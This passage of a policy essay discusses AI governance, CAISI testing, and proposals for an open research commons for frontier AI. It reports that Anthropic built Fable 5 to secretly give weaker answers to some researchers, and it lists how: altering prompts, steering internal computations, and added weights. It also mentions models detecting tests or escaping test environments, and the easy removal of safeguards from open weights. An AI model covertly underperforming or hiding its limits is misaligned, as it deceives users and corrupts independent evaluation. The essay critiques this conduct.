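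American developers have more to fear, because although CAISI cannot punish anyone, it belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the June order against Fable and Mythos. The distinction between testing and permission was already unclear in May. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined the voluntary programme on 5 May. The next day Kevin Hassett made his remark about proving models safe like drugs, and added that any testing under the planned order was "really quite likely" to extend to all AI companies, according to Claims Journal's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). Companies that had just volunteered could reasonably wonder how long testing would remain voluntary.

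The clearest sign that testing works as a form of approval would be that no company dared to release a model after a bad result. Outsiders can't check this, because CAISI's findings on unreleased models are secret. Even if every tested model eventually went on sale, the tests could have been harmless advice, or companies could have quietly changed whatever officials disliked.

The government can also put pressure on developers in a more ordinary way, as a customer. According to NIST, CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the government's main purchasing agency, to support tests of AI that the government may buy. The government could refuse to buy a model that failed, as any customer might, and the developer could still sell it to everyone else.

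Car safety offers a better way to make test results matter. As ABC News points out, the US government crashes cars with dummies inside into walls and publishes the results. American carmakers do not need government approval to sell a new car model, though they must certify that it meets federal standards. A car that meets them but gets a poor crash rating can still go on sale, and buyers can see the rating and choose another one. This approach would work less well for AI, because the people a model endangers are often not its customers, and some results would help attackers. But CAISI could publish its overall conclusions and the developer's reply without the attack methods.

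Separating the testers from the officials who can punish a company would also help. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes and recommends changes but cannot ground an aircraft, and Congress took it out of the Department of Transportation in 1974 to make it more independent. CAISI's reported move towards the White House would do the opposite. Supporters of the move hope it will bring the centre more money and influence, and it might. But developers would find it harder to treat a CAISI recommendation as mere advice, because the officials reading it could use export controls again.

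## What is the case for an open commons of researchers and officials?

Government testers usually see a new model only if its developer lets them, and academic researchers have even less say. In June 2026 academics learned that Anthropic had built its new model, Fable 5, to give some AI researchers worse answers without telling them. Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist who co-founded the software company Databricks and the AI search company Perplexity, responded by calling for a research commons where people outside the big companies could work on the most advanced AI. Two other researchers proposed independent institutions that would study frontier models and advise officials.

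### The hidden limits on Fable 5

Anthropic disclosed the restriction in Fable's system card, a 319-page document about the model's tests and safeguards. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) preserves the original wording. Fable openly passed requests for help with a cyberattack to an older model, Opus 4.8. If someone asked for help with frontier AI development, such as designing AI chips or the software that trains a large model, Fable would answer the question itself but less well, and these limits would "not be visible to the user".

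Anthropic listed three ways to weaken the answers. It could change the user's request before the model read it, push the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction, or train a small set of extra weights that altered its behaviour. The company expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. (The Stimson Center describes the hidden limits as a defence against distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, but Anthropic's original text lists distillation among the visible restrictions.)

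Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the company feared Fable would help other developers build equally dangerous models "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but a ban does little to stop people who are willing to break it. Secrecy has a practical advantage because users who could reword a refused request may just accept a mediocre answer.

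But secrecy would also have spoiled independent tests. An academic measuring how well Fable does AI research would have recorded too low a score, and any regulator who relied on the study would have underestimated the model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that critics worried about the effect on this kind of research.

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collected reactions to the policy. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" and anti-science. Dean Ball, who usually takes Anthropic's safety concerns seriously, called it "secret sabotage" and thought it helped those who say AI safety is an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own frontier research.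 The frontier would therefore keep moving, and Anthropic's lead over everyone else would grow. Anthropic could answer that it is more careful than its rivals, but outsiders would have no way to check that.

Anthropic apologised on 10 June and made the limits visible, so Fable now hands these requests to Opus 4.8 and tells the user. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic may legitimately refuse to help rivals build frontier models, whether for safety or competitive reasons, and objects only to the concealment. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* is more critical because Anthropic still withholds its best model from this kind of work.

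### Konwinski's argument

Konwinski also thinks the apology missed the point. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he writes of Anthropic's leaders: "The problem is that they assumed the decision was theirs to make."

This complaint would be odd if made about most companies, which may normally choose what they sell and to whom. It makes more sense if AI is infrastructure, and Konwinski compares it to railways, telephones and electricity. The law has long required railways and telephone companies to serve customers on fair terms, partly because those customers had no alternative. Konwinski does not ask for a similar rule for AI, and in June 2026 researchers did have alternatives, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and several open-weight models. His objection would be much stronger if one company were far ahead or if all the leading developers imposed the same limits.

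Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. But he worries that people who take those dangers seriously tend to assume that a few careful companies should control access. Those companies then also decide who may work at the frontier and which lines of research are allowed. He thinks many of their leaders are thoughtful, but he writes that "good intentions are not a governance system". He counts the concentration of power as another risk, alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons.

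Konwinski says nobody planned this concentration. Training a new frontier model costs billions of dollars, and universities can hardly get access to the best systems, although academic research made those systems possible. AI companies used to pay two or three times as much as universities and now pay more than ten times as much, according to *The fight to keep AI research in the open* (Heath, 2026), which summarises a podcast interview with Konwinski. In the interview he called the likely result "feudalism with better branding", with two or three companies owning the technology and everyone else renting it.

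Konwinski finds hope in the early internet. Telephone and computer companies had good reason to build closed networks, but engineers such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee designed open protocols that anyone could build on. The precedent shows that individual decisions can keep a technology open. It is a weaker guide to the cost of open AI, because copying a protocol is almost free. In *If open source is to win, it must go public*, Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) point out that even a free model is of little use to someone who cannot pay for the computers to run it.

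Konwinski also describes safety as a matter of error correction. Medicine and aviation became safer because capable people could challenge assumptions and find mistakes, so he wants more of the best researchers studying advanced AI. In one small example, a writer for Understanding AI asked Fable "What is protein?" and was visibly moved to the weaker model because the biology filter had misfired. By the time the article appeared, Fable answered the question normally. If the filter had secretly weakened the answer instead, the writer would not have known there was a mistake to report.

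Error correction works best when people survive the error and can undo it. An overcautious filter is easy to fix, but a developer who publishes the weights of a dangerous model cannot get them back. Wider participation in research could still help find the danger beforehand, which is a reason to let more people examine a model before its release, but not a reason to release it to everyone.

Konwinski proposes a commons that would bring together researchers from many institutions and give them frontier-scale computing, state-of-the-art models and support staff. Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for it. The essay does not propose a body to approve models, and it mentions neither the FDA nor the NIH.

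### Asawa and Gonzalez's third path

Parth Asawa and Joseph Gonzalez, computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, pay more attention to how such an institution might work with officials. Asawa and Gonzalez, in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, an essay from June 2026, reject the choice between trusting a few companies and publishing every model's weights. (They thank Konwinski for comments on a draft, so the two proposals are not fully independent.)

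Asawa and Gonzalez first argue that nearly everyone who understands how to train a frontier model works for a company that does it, so officials have to learn about the technology from the firms they might regulate. They want "neutral, deeply technical translators" who know how frontier training and testing work but are independent of those firms. They suggest that miscommunication may have contributed to the government's action against Fable that month. A translator could have told officials within hours whether weaker models found the same software flaws, which Anthropic later said they did.

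Asawa and Gonzalez compare this with nuclear weapons, but warn against taking the comparison too far. Governments kept weapon designs secret, but many independent scientists understood the physics well enough to warn the public and argue with officials. Asawa and Gonzalez think the situation in AI is worse in one way, because few people outside the companies know how the best systems are made or what they can do.

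Universities used to supply independent experts, but Asawa and Gonzalez consider them too poor to do frontier research or train the next generation. They therefore want new nonprofit institutions that would study both capabilities and safety, train researchers and policymakers, and share what they learned responsibly. They say that most existing outside groups mainly evaluate models that companies have already built, and that an institution that trained models itself would know much more about what to look for.

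The institutions would "sit between secrecy and unrestricted release". Patents are one precedent for a middle course, since an inventor gets a temporary monopoly in return for publishing how the invention works. For AI, Asawa and Gonzalez suggest giving trusted researchers secure white-box access, which means access to a model's weights and internal calculations as well as its answers. The kinds of access differ in what researchers can learn and what might go wrong:

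| What outsiders receive | What they can study | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from a hosted service | How the model behaves for ordinary users | The developer can weaken or end the access |
| White-box access on secured computers | Internal signs of deception; how easily the safeguards come off | Someone steals the weights or misuses a finding |
| Downloadable weights | The same, with no permission needed | Anyone can remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies |
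| Weights, training data and code | How training produced a behaviour | Others learn how to build a similar model |

A researcher might send a program to the computers that hold the model. The program could, for example, measure what happens inside the model when it lies, and the researcher would get the measurements but never a copy of the weights. thezvi, who is very critical of open frontier models in the newsletter *AI #179 Part 2*, also favours this kind of access for models that are too dangerous to publish, and warns against repeating Meta's mistake with its first Llama model in 2023. Meta let approved researchers download the weights, and copies soon spread across the internet.

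Some outsiders already have white-box access, but companies choose them, limit what they may study and can end the arrangement. Asawa and Gonzalez want governance standards instead. A committee could allocate time on a frontier model by comparing research proposals, as committees of astronomers do for large telescopes. The developer could object to a study that would expose its trade secrets, but not to one that might embarrass it.

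Asawa and Gonzalez briefly compare AI with medicine, a comparison they call "imperfect but useful". They point out that private companies develop drugs, but regulators, advisory bodies, outside researchers and public-health institutions all help to judge them. However, those outsiders get their evidence largely because the FDA can refuse to approve a drug. Asawa and Gonzalez hope that frontier developers will cooperate because credible independent institutions would make continued progress more acceptable to the public. But a company might agree in general and still refuse access to the one model that worries people. The European Commission has the power to demand access, but no American law gives that power to independent researchers.

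### LeCun and Chayes

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has long defended a more open approach. In October 2023, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would leave a few companies in control of AI. He would rather regulate uses of AI than research and development. Meta was then publishing the weights of its Llama models, so it had a commercial interest in his position. LeCun also doubts that today's kind of language model can lead to human-level intelligence. Someone who shares that doubt will see little danger in publishing such a model, and much of the dispute over openness is a disagreement about this forecast.

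Jennifer Chayes, who leads Berkeley's college of computing, has worked on a more cautious approach. She was one of three leaders of the expert group that California's governor convened after vetoing SB 1047. Its 2025 report recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices, that the state collect reports of harm, and that the law protect whistleblowers and outsiders who test models in good faith. Legal protection for testers would cost little and could help immediately, because a company's terms of service may forbid the experiments that would reveal a flaw. The group did not recommend government approval before release.

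### Who would decide on a release?

Suppose researchers in the commons train a model as good at finding software flaws as Mythos was, and some want to publish the weights. If the commons always publishes, criminals will get the model as well as hospitals. If the director decides, outsiders can object, as Konwinski did to Anthropic, that the director had no right to make the choice. The commons could ask a government agency or an expert panel to decide, but it would then need one of the bodies that Konwinski's essay leaves out.

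Neither Konwinski nor Asawa and Gonzalez give a rule for this case. Asawa and Gonzalez write that one blog post cannot settle the design, and want companies, academics, officials, funders and civil society to work it out together. That is fair for a short essay, but the participants disagree most about when a model is too dangerous to publish, and they would agree on a rule more easily before they had a particular model to argue over. The commons could adopt a charter that names the dangerous capabilities, requires tests for them before publication, and gives the decision to a board that has no stake in the model and publishes its reasons. The Asilomar scientists settled their precautions in front of reporters, but the NIH had to use its grant conditions to make laboratories follow them.

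Tan and colleagues say that "institutions accountable to the public", such as governments, national laboratories, universities and nonprofits, should host and maintain models. These institutions answer to different people, since voters can remove a government but a nonprofit's board may choose its own successors. Tan and colleagues accept that public projects can be slow and prone to capture, but reply that public institutions also produced GPS, the internet and the Hubble telescope. These examples show that good public projects are possible, though not how often such projects fail.

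Konwinski's own grant-making organisation, the Laude Institute, has already had trouble with accountability. Its Moonshots programme funds research on subjects such as health care and retraining workers, and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American academic research, contributes $17.25 million. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Oh Laude-y!*, compared the selection committee with the winners of the first round. Of 13 academics on the committee who seemed likely to apply, eight were on winning teams, including one who was on two. Overall, Laude funded 25 of 125 proposals.

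Those figures do not prove favouritism. Laude recruited leading researchers to the committee, and their proposals might have done well with any judges. Members may also have sat out decisions about their own teams. But the NIH barred people with a financial or career interest from its consensus panels to prevent such doubts. Several other committee members worked for Google, Microsoft or another technology company. Bak-Coleman argues that a company can influence research without corrupting anyone, by supporting honest scientists whose questions happen to suit it.

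Konwinski has a commercial interest too. He is a venture capitalist as well as a philanthropist, and he wants people to remain able to start new companies from discoveries. A commons could let him and other funders advise on its work but keep them off the boards that award grants or decide on releases.

Public money brings a different kind of dependence. FedScoop's *NSF, NVIDIA partner to support development of open AI models for science* notes that in 2025 the NSF cancelled hundreds of grants that did not fit the administration's priorities, including work on misinformation. Advisers who could lose their funding over an unwelcome finding would not be very neutral. The commons would be better protected if it had several funders, none of which could close it alone.

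### Can a commons afford frontier research?

Existing programmes are small compared with the cost of frontier AI.

| Programme | Money | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Laude Institute | $100 million from Konwinski, plus the NSF's $17.25 million for Moonshots | Early-stage grants to 15 teams by June 2026; 25 first-round Moonshots awards; Terminal-Bench, a widely used test of AI agents |
| Ai2's open models for science | $75 million from the NSF and $77 million from Nvidia | A computing cluster, in use since May 2026, to build open models for scientists |
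| National AI Research Resource, pilot | Mostly computing that agencies and companies contribute | Computing time and other resources for several hundred research projects since 2024 |

Laude spends its money mainly on outside laboratories. McKay reports in *Databricks Co-founder Launches Laude Institute, Stakes His Own $100 Million* that the first grant was $3 million a year for a new AI laboratory at Berkeley, starting in 2027. Konwinski's $100 million could support that laboratory for 33 years, but it would cover only 5% of the cost of a $2 billion frontier model.

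Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, is a Seattle nonprofit that already trains large models and publishes nearly everything about them. The $152 million it received from the NSF and Nvidia is for building models for fields such as biology, energy and materials science. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) announced in May that the first of the new computers were running. Even if Ai2 spent all $152 million on one model, it would be spending less than a tenth of that $2 billion.

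The National AI Research Resource is the closest thing the United States has to a public commons for AI computing. In 2023 the federal task force that designed it estimated that the full version, which researchers across the country would share, would cost $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year. The government has so far run only a pilot. Public laboratories have also begun to help with the cost of using models. In May 2026 Argonne National Laboratory opened a service that runs AI models for researchers around the country, according to Globus' *News Archive, May 2026* (2026).

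Konwinski concedes that the commons could not match the big companies' budgets, but he hopes that scarcity will lead to new methods the companies overlook. He told his interviewers, "They fight in roads, we can fight in ditches." Benchmarks are one area where the commons could compete, because developers work to improve whatever the popular tests measure. For example, a small team built Terminal-Bench, and the leading companies now report their scores on it.

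Ai2's models also show what researchers can do without the most capable system. The institute publishes the training data for its Olmo 3 model and copies of the model saved during training, which allowed researchers at Arb Research and several universities to study how test questions get into training data. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) describes their finding that reworded benchmark questions in the training data can make a model seem to improve more than it has. A regulator that relied on public benchmarks would need to know this, and it would be very hard to establish with a closed model.

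Researchers cannot study other questions by waiting for cheap models to match today's frontier models. A small model may be unable to recognise that it is being tested or to break out of its test environment, so experiments on it would reveal little about whether a frontier model will do these things. For this work the commons would need access to the companies' models, and its computing budget could then be much smaller.

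Low popularity is another weakness. Tan and colleagues found that in May 2025 people were downloading one of Meta's Llama models 6 million times a month and a comparable Olmo model 29,000 times. They conclude that private companies trained all the strongest and most widely used open models. This matters little for research, because scientists do not need a popular model, but it matters a good deal if the commons is meant to free ordinary businesses from dependence on a few suppliers.

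Pay may be a harder problem than computing. Schneier's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* advises universities not to compete with technology companies on pay, and to build a broad system in which researchers at every level can do well. That advice suits a university better than it suits an institution meant to employ people with recent frontier experience, though some people do accept much less money for interesting work in the public interest.

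A nonprofit that needs billions of dollars may also stop being a nonprofit. OpenAI began as one and then created a for-profit business to raise capital, and Asawa and Gonzalez admit that their plan may give readers déjà vu. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* reports that foundations asked Stella Biderman, who leads the small open-source laboratory EleutherAI, how they could be sure it would not "pull an OpenAI". The laboratory's leaders had refused an investor's offer to raise $100 million, more than 30 times its annual budget, if it gave up its nonprofit status.

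Asawa and Gonzalez answer that governments, companies and philanthropists should support the new institutions "in perpetuity". An endowment that spends 5% of its value each year would need $2 billion to provide $100 million a year, enough for a good research institute with access to other people's models. It would need $20 billion to provide $1 billion a year, which might pay for frontier training every few years. A few rich donors or one act of Congress could probably fund the smaller institute.

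### Does spreading capability spread danger?

The newsletter writer thezvi argues that publishing the weights of a sufficiently advanced model is unsafe and cannot be made safe, because users can easily remove any safeguard. If enough dangerous models circulated, governments might respond with intrusive surveillance of everyone who could run one, so keeping a few models closed could leave people freer than publishing them all. Openness could then lead to more central control, the opposite of what Konwinski's worry about power would suggest.

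AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that openness should be the default, and that governments should restrict a model only if they have good evidence of an unacceptable risk that they cannot reduce at lower cost. The model's own safeguards are one protection among many. Software companies can also repair flaws, and suppliers of synthetic DNA can screen their customers. If open models always stay behind closed ones, every business will have to rent its most important tools from a few firms.

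The commentary, published in August 2025, rested partly on the claim that the best models gave bad actors only negligible help. The Mythos preview made that claim hard to believe eight months later. The commentary's rule is easier to defend, because it allows restrictions once the evidence is good. The commentary would even allow mandatory outside evaluations before release, if the developer then made and documented its own decision.

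The Stimson Center would prioritize patching over restrictions. It criticizes the administration for proposing to cut $700 million from the main federal agency for civilian cybersecurity while restricting access to Mythos. But it grants that a temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of its kind.

Asawa and Gonzalez largely accept the danger, and they expect governments to forbid an open model as capable as Mythos. Their institutions could study such a model while keeping it closed. That would spread knowledge more widely without giving everyone the capability, but knowledge can be dangerous too. A paper on a cheaper way to train models would help a careless developer as much as a careful one. Anthropic had the same worry when it limited Fable, and a commons would face it whenever it decided what to publish.

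### What followed the Open Frontier meeting

Laude held Open Frontier at the Exploratorium in San Francisco on 30 June 2026. *The AI frontier is closing* (Heath, 2026) describes AI researchers and people from industry spending the day worrying that a few closed companies held too much of the field's talent, computing and data. Konwinski told them that the frontier would close only through decisions made by people like them. In his essay the next day, he wrote that those present "resolved to manifest the open research commons".

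No institution on the scale he described appears to have opened by early December. Laude has continued to give grants, Ai2 has its new computers, and the national research resource is still far short of the full version planned in 2023.

Open weights got more attention than the commons. In late July many technology companies signed a letter supporting open-weight models, after reports that the White House might ban Chinese ones. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, promoted the letter, and OpenAI, Google and SpaceX added their names. Thezvi considers the letter self-interested. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who trains or runs a model, so it gains if models are cheap and plentiful, and the signatories were not offering to publish their most valuable products. Amodei did not sign, but said that Anthropic had never asked for a ban on open weights. He wanted mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently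 capable model, open or closed.

The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, met several AI developers around the same time to discuss how American open models could catch up with Chinese ones. Government money for that purpose would probably go to companies that can publish a competitive model quickly. It would not by itself pay for neutral advisers or give independent researchers secure access to closed models. Those are the parts of Asawa and Gonzalez's plan that bear most directly on whether a model is safe to release.
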